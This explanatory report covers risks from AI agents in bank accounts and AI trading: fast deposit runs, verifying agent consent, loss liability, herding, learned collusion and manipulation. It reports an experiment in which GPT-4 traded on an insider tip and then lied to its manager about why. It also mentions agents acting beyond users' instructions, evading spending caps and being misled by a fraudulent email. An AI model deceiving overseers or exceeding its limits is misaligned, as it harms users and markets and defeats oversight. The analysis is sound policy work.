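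Foster wants the Fed to see each bank's position in real time. It may now have to rely on a three-month-old financial report, he told Banking Dive. Large banks already have software that tracks their finances around the clock, but most small ones don't. He proposed free, open-source software that would handle a bank's accounts and show the Fed what the bank could pledge as collateral, even if a run began at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. He thought AI coding agents could write a first version.

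This would help because the Fed can't safely lend within minutes if it doesn't know what a bank owns. But thousands of banks running the same programs would share the same flaws, which is what worries Breeden and the IMF about cyberattacks. Foster answers that the government would defend this software first.

After SVB failed, the Fed created an emergency programme that lent against banks' bonds at face value, even if their market price was lower. It had about $74 billion in loans outstanding on 19 April 2023, according to GAO (2023), the US Congress's audit office. In the earlier example of Diamond and Dybvig's model, this is like lending the bank a full dollar against each dollar of its loans, so that it never has to sell them at 75 cents. The government also guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. Officials had from Friday to Sunday to decide on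 these measures. They would have much less time if AI agents emptied a bank on a weekday morning.

Banks could also delay large transfers that agents request, either for a set time such as 30 minutes or until the customer confirms them. This would restore some of the delay that existed when customers made transfers themselves, and it fits Barr's call for technical controls on what agents can do. It would also annoy customers who use agents to avoid approving transfers. A permanent limit would be safer than one introduced during a crisis, because depositors who expect a new limit have a reason to withdraw their money before it starts.

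Customers could agree to leave some of their money in the bank for a fixed period, as they already do with certificates of deposit, although this is less convenient than an ordinary account. The coalitions in the experiment by Fu and colleagues worked in a similar way. Banks could also try to calm depositors. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a study listed by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, used a language model to simulate depositors who had just read a viral post about their bank, and tested direct, personalized messages from the bank as a remedy. A message won't stop an agent that has already sent the money, so a bank might need to publish reassuring figures in a form that agents check before they act.

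Capital requirements are a weaker defence against a fast run. Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs its losses, which gives depositors less reason to run. But that money isn't set aside as cash, so a bank with plenty of capital can still be short of cash to pay out on a given morning. Margaret Tahyar and Andrew Olmem, two lawyers whom POPVOX (2025) lists as witnesses for Johnson's hearing, wanted regulators to treat capital as one tool alongside deposit insurance, supervision and rules on liquid assets.

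### The missing figures

The most useful number we lack is the share of deposits that agents can move without a person approving the transfer, split into insured and uninsured deposits. In the worked example, withdrawals by agents would barely affect the bank if they controlled 2% of its deposits, but it could run out of cash if they controlled 25%, all uninsured. Banks can't yet measure this share reliably, partly because they often can't tell an agent from its owner.

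Even a good estimate would need context, because an agent that can move $1 million but only has permission to pay the gas bill isn't much of a threat. Supervisors would also want to know what customers tell their agents to do when a bank looks weak. The companies that run the agents could answer this better than the banks, and could also say how many of a bank's customers use the same model.

A small scare would also be informative. If a rumor about a regional bank spread on a Saturday, investigators could compare customers who use agents with similar customers who don't, and see who moved money first and how much of it was insured. If the two groups withdrew at about the same rate, that would be good evidence for the sceptics. Barr's warning would look much stronger if agents withdrew their customers' money within ten minutes, before most of the other customers had heard the rumor.

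Supervisors could test how fast a bank can borrow before a scare happens. They could ask a few banks to draw on the discount window at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long the money takes to arrive.

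## Can a bank tell whether an agent has the customer's permission?

A bank usually can't tell. If an AI agent logs in with a customer's password, the login looks much like the customer's own. If the agent uses a connection the bank has approved, the bank knows which company runs the agent but not what the customer asked the agent to do.

Suppose a customer has $8,000 in her checking account. She tells her agent to keep enough there for the month's bills and send the rest to her savings account at another bank. The agent estimates her bills at $3,000 and asks her bank to send $5,000.

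Barr said banks could not verify authenticity, consent or alignment with the customer's instructions. To verify the first two in this case, the bank would need proof of which program sent the request and a record of the permission she gave. Alignment is the hardest to verify because the bank would have to know her instruction and check the agent's estimate of her bills. Without this evidence, the bank can't verify the transfer, even if it is exactly what she wanted.

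### What the banks have reported

On 22 October 2026, 25 days before Barr's speech, the news site Axios published a fuller account of what banks were seeing. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said that many cases were probably "customers giving their username or password to an AI agent" that the bank had not vetted. Sharing a login this way breaks the bank's terms of service. So the agents described as unauthorized in headlines often have the customer's permission but not the bank's.

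Some cases may be more serious. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of users' instructions. But a bank doesn't normally see those instructions, so it would probably learn of such a case only when a customer complained. Barr may have relied on the same bank reports as Axios, so his speech and the press coverage shouldn't count as two independent sources.

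Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo have responded by restricting outside agents' access to accounts, according to *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog.

### How an agent gets into an account

| Route | What the bank sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | A correct login, often from an unfamiliar computer | Whether the customer, her agent or a thief is using it |
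| Control of her browser | Her usual computer, already logged in | That software is doing the clicking, unless its speed gives it away |
| Approved connection | Which company is asking, and what access she agreed to | What she told the agent to do |

A bank that gets a correct password from an unfamiliar computer will often text the customer a security code. The code stops an agent only if the agent can't read the customer's messages. Bot Mutiny says Reuters tested Meta's agent Muse and found it could retrieve text from the messaging app Signal through permissions on the user's device. Meta says Muse has this access only if the user grants it. An agent with similar access to text messages could read the bank's code and enter it, and the bank would think the customer had done so.

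With an approved connection, the agent's company sends the customer to the bank's own website, where she logs in and chooses what to share, so she never gives the agent her password. The bank then gives the company a *token*, a digital key that allows only the access she chose. She can cancel it later without changing her password. Many of these connections only let a company read balances and past transactions, so an agent may need another way to move money.

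### How far consumer agents have spread

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

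OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT Wallet in November, a feature that lets agents help users choose and pay for products (Wilson, 2026, *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*). But a report from Okta found that most consumers aren't ready to let agents shop unsupervised (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*). Okta sells software for checking identities, so it has an interest in that finding.

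None of these figures shows how many people have connected an agent to a bank account, or how many let it send money without asking them first. For example, someone who uses Muse only to plan holidays counts toward the 10 million.

The number of cryptocurrency payments by agents is even less useful. The figure of 138 million that appeared in coverage of Barr's speech matches one from the research firm Chainalysis for payments on a network called Base, which Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a month earlier. Other firms have measured how much money moved through x402, the main payment system for such purchases:

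- TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three networks since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each.
- Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about $15 million in 109.6 million payments, or 14 cents each.

The count is also easy to inflate. A company that processes these payments often covers the network fee, so someone can send money back and forth between their own accounts at almost no cost. Ordinary automated programs can use x402 too. Even at face value, $52.7 million is tiny compared with US bank deposits, and the money was never in the kind of account Barr was talking about.

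### Checking who is asking

Barr proposed four safeguards, which Charles quotes: strict authentication, explicit consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. The $5,000 transfer is a useful test of these safeguards because it could go wrong in two ways even if the agent is genuine.

In the first case, a thief emails the customer pretending to be her savings bank and says that her account number has changed. The agent reads the email in her inbox, treats it as genuine and replaces the number. In the second case, the agent uses the right account but overlooks a $1,200 insurance bill due next week. She needs $4,200 for bills, so the agent should have sent only $3,800.

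*Authentication* means proving who is making the request. An agent's company could add a digital signature to each request, and the bank could check the signature against a list of companies it trusts. Payment networks have built systems like this for shopping. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets an online shop check an agent's signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives an agent its own substitute card number, so the card issuer can tell that software is paying. Both are for card purchases, but the customer's $5,000 is going from one bank account to another.

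The customer would have to set this up once and could then use only agents her bank recognized, which might exclude a good agent from a small company. In return, the bank could reject a thief's program that pretended to be her agent. But authentication wouldn't stop either of the two faulty transfers, because both come from her real agent. It also doesn't work on an agent that doesn't identify itself. An agent that controls her browser can hide that it is software, and it would have to do so to work at a bank that blocks every agent it detects.

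### Checking what the customer approved

To get explicit consent, the bank could ask the customer on her phone whether to send $5,000 to a particular account, and wait for her to approve it with her fingerprint. The approval should cover only that amount and that account. Since 2019, European banks have had to tie approvals of online payments to the amount and the recipient, so an approval for one payment can't be used for another. The fingerprint matters because an agent that controls her phone might be able to press an ordinary "approve" button itself.

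One approval message a month is no trouble for the customer, but if her agent makes 30 payments a month, she may start approving them without reading. The thief's transfer could get through this way, since few people know their savings account number by heart. It would help if the bank also showed the account holder's name, or warned her that the name didn't match. Many British banks already check whether the name matches. The insurance mistake is harder to catch because the message would show the right account and a plausible amount.

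She could instead give permission in advance, for example for up to $6,000 a month to her own savings account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called *mandates* to store what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Her bank could check the transfer against such a record if it received one. Without one, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), published after a banking conference in November.

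An advance permission is only as precise as the customer makes it. The insurance mistake fits within her $6,000 limit, so the bank would find that she had consented to it. The record doesn't include her purpose, which was to have her bills paid.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Technical limits apply regardless of how the agent or the customer interprets the customer's permission. The bank might let an agent read balances but not send money, or send money only to accounts that the customer personally added. It might also cap the daily amount and hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours.

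These limits are the best defense against the thief. The changed account number isn't on her list of approved accounts, so the bank refuses or holds the transfer even if nobody notices that the email is false. The limits don't prevent the insurance mistake, because the agent is sending an ordinary amount to an approved account.

How well a spending limit works depends greatly on where it is stored. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to raise spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). This appears to be the source of the figure Charles gave without a citation. An agent that can reach its own settings may be able to change a cap there, but it can't change one on the bank's computers unless the bank lets it.

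Strict limits make an agent less useful. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the customer's $5,000 would take five days to move, and she would lose a few days' interest. A thief who took over the agent could still send $1,000 a day until somebody noticed.

### Rules and values inside the agent

The last safeguard is the agent's own behavior. A rule, such as "never change an account number because of an email", covers a case that somebody has foreseen. A value is more general. For example, a developer might train the agent to look after its user's interests and to check with her before doing anything she would find hard to undo.

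The rule would stop the thief's transfer. But if her savings bank really did change her account number, for example after a merger, she would have to enter the new number herself. No rule about account numbers would help with the insurance bill. An agent with good values might notice that it was unsure about her bills and leave an extra $1,500 in checking, or ask her. Of Barr's safeguards, only this one has a good chance of catching that mistake before the agent asks for the money.

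It is also the one the bank is least able to verify. The developer trains the agent, and the bank can't inspect the result or know when the developer has changed it. Testing can't guarantee that a language model will always follow a rule, and values are even harder to test because they leave more room for judgment. The agent's values may also conflict with the bank's interests, since an agent designed only to protect its user's money has a strong reason to leave a troubled bank before other customers do.

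A bank would therefore be unwise to treat an agent's good behavior as one of its own controls. For the $5,000 transfer, the bank's list of approved accounts and a careful agent acting for the customer would provide most of the protection. Asking her to approve each payment adds less protection than it seems to, though it gives the bank a record of her consent if she later disputes the transfer.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

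That record matters because of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the main US law on electronic payments from consumers' accounts. If a customer disputes a transfer in court, the bank has to prove that she authorized it. Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits her losses from transfers she didn't authorize. She generally loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her password, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days.

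These limits may not protect someone who gave her password to an agent. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker access to her account bears the whole loss if that person does more than she allowed, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had her permission. The interpretation was written for people, but a bank could easily argue that it also applies to an agent.

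| What happened to the $5,000 | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief stole her password and sent the money | The bank, apart from the first $50 or $500 |
| Her agent overlooked a bill and sent too much to her savings | The customer, though she still has the money and loses only any late fees |
| A false email led her agent to pay a thief | Unclear |

The last case is difficult because both sides have a reasonable argument. The bank can argue that the customer let the agent make transfers and is responsible for its mistakes, much as she would be if the thief had tricked her into sending the money herself. She can argue that the thief in effect controlled the transfer and never had her permission. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

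Some banks have tried to settle the question in their customer terms. Wells Fargo was telling customers they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, PYMNTS reported on 24 November in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Citi, PNC and Citizens have taken a similar position, according to the blog post *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026).

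Customers can't sign away their rights under the 1978 law, so if a thief steals a password, the limits of $50 and $500 apply whatever the bank's terms say. The new terms probably matter most in unclear cases like the false email, where they could discourage a customer from making a claim she might win. In early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

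Who pays for losses also affects how safe agents become. The agent's developer is best placed to make it ignore false emails, and the bank to hold a payment to a new account. If customers bear every loss, neither company has much financial reason to act. But if banks bear every loss, including those from agents they never approved, they have a strong reason to block agents altogether. A sensible compromise would make the bank responsible for transfers that break the limits it agreed to, and the developer responsible when its agent ignores the user's instructions.

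### Safety or competition

A bank that blocks agents can protect its profits as well as its customers. If the customer's checking account pays 0.1% and her savings account pays 4%, a bank that stops the $5,000 transfer for security reasons also keeps a very cheap deposit. She loses $195 a year in interest, and fraud statistics won't include that loss.

A similar dispute is already under way in online shopping. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements. Banks that block agents could similarly be accused of trying to keep customers' money in low-interest deposits.

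The security argument is still serious. A coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks may also have to repay a customer whose password leaks from a company they have never dealt with.

The alternatives a bank offers can help distinguish the two motives. If it is worried mainly about fraud, it can block shared passwords but give outside agents an approved connection, with the same limits it puts on its own agent. It is harder to defend a bank that blocks outside agents while promoting its own, or that lets them read balances but never move money to a competitor. Price also matters because, although these connections cost money to run, a high enough fee would work much like a block. In 2025 JPMorgan began negotiating fees with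 the companies that connect customers' accounts to other financial apps.

The US Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers some right to get their own data from their banks, and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for one. Congress was thinking of human agents, and nobody has settled whether software qualifies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules under this part of the Act in October 2024, and banking groups sued the same day. The bureau later decided to rewrite the rules. In August 2025 it asked for comments on who should count as a customer's representative and whether banks could charge for access. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rules until it finished reconsidering them.

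Even the 2024 version would have settled only part of the argument about agents. It covered access to information, including the details needed to set up a payment, but it didn't require banks to carry out transfers that an agent requested. If a customer's bank offers no approved way for an agent to move her money, she can still give the agent her password, which leaves the bank with the least evidence of what she has allowed.

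## Would AI traders herd, collude or manipulate markets?

A program that trades for a fund has the fund's permission, so the checks that would help with agents in bank accounts do little for trading. Barr worries about what many authorized trading programs might do together, and what a single program might learn to do for profit.

Funds could herd because they rely on the same few models, trading programs could learn to collude, and a program told to maximize profit could manipulate prices to do so. Of the three risks, collusion has the strongest support from simulations, and herding would require the least change in how funds already work.

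Jonathan Hall gave an early version of these warnings in *Monsters in the deep*, a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system. He worried that trading programs built on neural networks (software that learns from data instead of following written rules) could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that the programs' incentives could come to differ from the public's. For example, a program that makes money when prices swing might learn to make the swings bigger.

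### How much trading AI decides

There is no good public figure for how much trading AI does. Computers have placed most orders in US shares for well over a decade, but much of that software follows rules that people wrote. Many funds also use machine learning to forecast prices. Barr's caveat that few traders let generative AI trade by itself applies to a newer and much smaller activity. Breeden made a similar caveat at Sintra in June.

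Klement (2026) agreed in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, published nine days after Barr's speech. He discussed a simulation by the MIT economist Andrew Lo and colleagues of what happens as more investors use generative AI. Klement said he normally skips simulations, but had no choice because AI-driven investing wasn't yet a major share of the market.

According to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, AI featured in 19% of patent applications on algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half every year since 2020. This evidence is indirect, because a firm may never trade with the technology it tries to patent.

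### Why similarity matters

Suppose N funds trade the same bond. Each is as likely to buy as to sell, and the typical size of its daily trade is σ (strictly, σ is the standard deviation of its net purchases). The correlation ρ measures how closely any two funds' trades match. If ρ is 0, one fund's trade says nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they always trade together. The spread of the funds' total trades, again a standard deviation, is:

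√(Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

The part under the root adds up two things. Each fund contributes its own variance, σ², and each fund also contributes ρσ² for every other fund it resembles. With 100 funds there are 100 terms of the first sort and 9,900 of the second, so a small correlation goes a long way. If σ is $10 million, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Spread of total trades |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100m |
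| 0.1 | $330m |
| 0.5 | $711m |
| 1 | $1,000m |

Funds can cause trouble even when they are far from identical. Moving from 0 to 0.1 on the scale more than triples the total, while moving from 0.5 to 1 adds only 41%.

Using several models reduces the spread, but less so if the models learned from similar data. Suppose the 100 funds divide evenly among four models, with a correlation of 0.5 between funds that use the same model and none between the rest. The spread drops from $711 million to $361 million. If the four models learned from much the same data, so that funds using different models have a correlation of 0.2, the spread is $529 million. Barr mentioned overlapping training data as well as the small number of models, and in this example the overlap adds $168 million to the spread.

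The formula doesn't give the effect on prices, which depends on who takes the other side of the trades. Roughly $1 trillion of US Treasury bonds change hands on a normal day, so an extra $711 million of selling would have little effect on their prices, but the same amount of selling in a small company's shares would cause a crash.

A shared flaw or a planted story can push the correlation close to 1 for a few minutes, even among funds that usually disagree. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1%, briefly wiping out some $136 billion, and recovered within minutes once people knew the post was false. Traders and simple news-reading programs caused that fall, without language models. A language model might be better able to detect that no other outlet had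 the story. But if it treated a hoax as true, every fund using it would probably make the same mistake.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan asked whether correlated behavior might be the greatest danger from AI. He cited the precedent of portfolio insurance, a strategy popular in 1987 in which programs sold stock futures as share prices fell, to limit a fund's losses. Many funds used it, so falling prices led to selling, which lowered prices further. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%.

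Rajan then asked how likely such behavior was. He had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rewrite the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, got three different poems, and concluded that differences between models weaken coordination. I put little weight on the poems. All three still have a white lamb that follows Mary everywhere, and a trade depends far more on content than on wording. Three models could write very different notes on an inflation report and all advise selling.

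### Do language models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They had language models play a laboratory game that economists had earlier run with people, including finance professionals.

In a typical version, an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100. Players take turns. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier players did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The price starts at $50 and adjusts after every trade.

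Say the first player buys. The price rises to $70 because the purchase suggests a good hint. If the second player's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth $50 to her on average, so she should sell rather than copy the first player.

Copying can make sense if the price adjusts too slowly. Suppose two players have bought but the price has only reached $60. A third player with a bad hint should still buy, since two good hints and one bad one make the asset worth $70 on average.

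Hansen and Lee report that the language models herded less than people did, relying mostly on their private hints instead of the market trend. The models chose rationally in about three-fifths to nearly all of their decisions, depending on the model and the version of the game, while the professionals did so in about half. If investors took advice from such models, there might be fewer bubbles driven by people copying each other's purchases.

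However, the models in the study also showed some human biases, and they herded when they were explicitly told to maximize profit and herding was the profitable choice. A fund would probably give its trading program that instruction. Hansen and Lee say this kind of herding improves market discipline but could still matter for financial stability.

The result addresses only part of Barr's concern. Each player in the game gets her own hint, so a player who follows it adds new information to the market. If 40 funds give the same inflation report to the same model, they all get the same hint, and the more closely each one follows it, the more alike they trade. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that AI traders will copy one another more than people do, but it provides little evidence about traders who agree because they learned from the same data. In a discussion of *Financial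 Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu likewise noted that theory alone doesn't settle whether AI would increase or reduce herding.

Other experiments suggest that these models are less calm. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let language models trade with one another in a simulated auction. The models sold their winners too readily and held on to their losers, as human investors tend to, and they expected recent price moves to continue. Their trading produced market patterns like those in a 1988 experiment on bubbles with human traders, and changing the models' instructions changed the size of the bubbles. If the same is true in real markets, a set of instructions that many funds copy could matter as much as the choice of model.

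The type of AI matters as well. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund, where investors can gain by leaving before the others do. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but pulled out too much money when there was a risk of default. Language models behaved less uniformly. To predict whether traders using AI will herd, a supervisor would therefore have to ask which AI they use and what they have told it to do.

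### How programs learn to collude

The best-known experiment is about pricing and came out before most people had heard of language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each one kept a table scoring every price it could charge, given what both had charged last time. It usually picked the highest-scoring price, sometimes tried another at random, and then updated the score of the price it had charged based on its profit.

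The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they settled on high prices. Their extra profit was about 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. With four programs it was still 56%.

To find out why the prices stayed high, Calvano and his colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The programs had learned to punish each other for undercutting, so the other program cut its price in response, and both gradually raised their prices again over the next several rounds.

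Trading programs could do something similar by holding back their orders. Suppose two programs correctly estimate that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 400 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| What the programs do | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back and buy 1,000 shares | $105.00 | $5,000 each |
| Both compete and buy 1,333 shares | $106.67 | $4,444 each |
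| One holds back, the other buys 1,500 | $106.25 | $3,750 and $5,625 |

A program that stops cooperating with its rival gains $625 once. If the rival then competes hard for two rounds, the program loses $556 in each, so it would have earned more by continuing to cooperate.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can learn to collude. They first worked out in theory when well-informed speculators could collude, then replaced the speculators in the model with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs kept earning more than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

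The programs colluded in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was in the market. When there was little, each program could detect from the price when its rival had bought too much, and retaliated, as in the example. In a presentation at the ECB's Sintra forum, Goldstein (2026) called this collusion by "artificial intelligence".

With a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy for that, but the programs colluded anyway. He called this kind of collusion "artificial stupidity". A program tries a big order, the price happens to jump against it, and it takes a large loss. It then gives the big order a bad score and hardly ever tries it again, even though the order was a good idea. Small orders lose less when luck is bad, so the programs keep using them. Both programs end up placing small orders, and each profits from the other's caution.

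Collusion costs other investors money. In the table, someone who sells to the programs gets $105 for a share worth $110 when the programs collude, and $106.67 when they compete. Collusion also makes the price a worse guide to the share's value. Goldstein reports that markets became less liquid too, meaning that a given order moves the price more. On an ordinary day this is closer to a hidden fee than to a threat to financial stability, but if 40 funds started selling at once, low liquidity would make prices fall further.

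These results may apply only partly to real markets. The programs learned over an enormous number of rounds, against a few rivals and under rules that never changed. A fund that tried random orders for hundreds of thousands of rounds with real money would go broke or lose its clients long before it learned anything. It could train its program in a simulator first, though, and the program might enter the market having already learned to hold back. More competitors should make collusion harder, as they did in the pricing experiment.

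There is some evidence from outside finance that programs can learn to collude when real money is at stake. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer from sudden changes in pricing which stations used the software, so this isn't proof, but two programs learning to compete less aggressively would produce that pattern.

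### When moving the price pays

In these experiments, the programs collude by trading too little. Manipulation usually means trading in a way that misleads others, which takes more foresight because the program has to lose money or take a risk now to change what other traders do later.

The programs in the first experiments by Dou and colleagues mostly reacted to current conditions. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper from the same research, is about programs that plan, taking into account how today's order will change tomorrow's market. It adds traders who buy because the price has been rising, and traders with limited money who bet against mispriced shares.

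For example, two such programs buy a share worth $100 and push its price up to $105. Trend followers notice the rise and push the price to $115. Skeptics who think the price is too high run out of money to bet against it. The programs then sell together, at $109 on average, and the price drops back to $100. Nothing about the company has changed, and the trend followers have lost what the programs gained.

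Goldstein says the programs in the research learned to coordinate on such price paths, first creating a bubble and then a crash-like reversal. This is closer to Barr's worry about stability than ordinary collusion is, but it depends on enough investors chasing rising prices and on other traders not noticing. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) likewise describes it as something informed AI speculators "could" do to such investors.

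Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies to compare three kinds of learning program: one that looked for mispriced assets, one that manipulated the market, and one that followed the herd. The herd followers caused the most frequent but shortest episodes of market stress, while the manipulators caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should target particular behavior instead of setting the same limits on volatility or turnover for everyone. The study is a small pilot, and it can't show whether a program whose only goal was profit would turn to manipulation, because Zheng made manipulation part of the second program's goal.

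A different possibility is that language models might break the law on market abuse even though their training data covers it extensively. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a struggling company and received a tip from a colleague about an unannounced merger. It had been told that insider trading was prohibited, but it usually traded on the tip and then gave its manager another reason for the trade. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers deliberately put it under pressure. But the experiment shows that telling a model about a rule may not be enough if it also has a strong instruction to make money.

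### Brunnermeier's warning at Jackson Hole

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, took these worries further in a speech to central bankers on 29 August 2026, at the Kansas City Fed's annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argued that AI could come to understand human traders much better than they understand it. He called this *asymmetric understanding*.

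His example comes from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a 37th move so strange that expert commentators took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. A human trader who sees a price drop for no apparent reason is in the same position as those commentators, but must also decide whether to risk money.

This matters because markets rely on people who buy when prices fall too far. A trader needs some confidence that the price is wrong before she buys. If she can't tell whether an AI's trades reflect an error or information she lacks, she will probably wait. Brunnermeier expects human traders to provide less liquidity under these conditions and to make shocks worse instead of absorbing them.

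He also thinks collusion could help manipulators hide. If ten programs have each learned to buy a little at the same moment, they can drive up the price of a thinly traded share without any one of them buying enough to attract attention. But he doesn't claim AI traders will necessarily coordinate more than people. He points out that after AlphaGo, human Go players who studied with AI began to play more creatively and with more variety.

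Brunnermeier describes his paper as speculative and focused on extreme scenarios, and says AI's advantages probably outweigh its dangers. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers which "frame stark alternatives" can help the discussion, according to Ann Saphir's Reuters report. But she and other central bankers were paying more attention to more immediate problems.

I think Rajan's reply contains the best objection. He asked whether the future pits humans against AI, or humans with AI against other humans with AI. In the second case, a trader facing a strange price drop would have her own model to consult. He also asked whether AI might keep buying while people panic. The results from Hansen and Lee give that possibility some support, although a laboratory game with small stakes is a weak test of how anyone would behave under pressure.

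### What trading halts can do

A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during the day stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Each company's shares also have their own limits, which pause trading in them for five minutes.

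Trading halts work best against a false story like the one in 2013, because 15 minutes is enough time to check it with the White House. They help less when the funds have all reached the same conclusion from true information. The funds will still want to sell when trading resumes, though the pause gives buyers time to arrive.

Halts can also bring selling forward, since traders who expect one may rush to sell first. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the rule. Brunnermeier fears that AI traders would be particularly good at exploiting halts. They could trigger one deliberately to shut out rivals, or take positions to profit when trading resumes. He accepts that circuit breakers have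 been useful in flash crashes so far.

This protection doesn't cover US Treasury bonds, which trade mostly between dealers and funds and have no market-wide halt like the one for shares. In October 2014 their prices rose sharply and fell back within about 12 minutes, and officials had trouble explaining why.

A "kill switch" that turned off all AI trading would go further, but Brunnermeier thinks it could do more harm than the crash. Programs place most of the orders that other traders trade against, and many hold a position in one market to offset a risk in another. Switching them off would expose those positions to losses and leave few traders to deal with. He would instead build a separate, slower market for simple orders, so that people could still trade if the fast one failed. Splitting trading this way would reduce liquidity in both markets on normal days.

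Limits on each firm's trading don't require anyone to understand the program. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. US rules already required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. A hard limit on how much a program can buy or lose in a day works just as well on a language model. But it doesn't prevent herding, because 100 funds can each stay within a $10 million limit and sell $1 billion together.

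### What the law can reach

Collusion and manipulation can go on without setting off a circuit breaker, so the law matters more for them.

| | Would a halt help? | Is it illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Yes, most of all against false news | No, if each fund decides for itself |
| Learned collusion | No, since prices don't lurch | Probably not in the US without an agreement |
| Manipulation | Only if the price moves a lot | Yes, but US cases usually turn on intent |

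Whether trading counts as manipulation under US law often depends on the trader's intent. *Spoofing*, for example, is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, to create a false impression of demand. That intent distinguishes spoofing from the cancellations honest traders make constantly.

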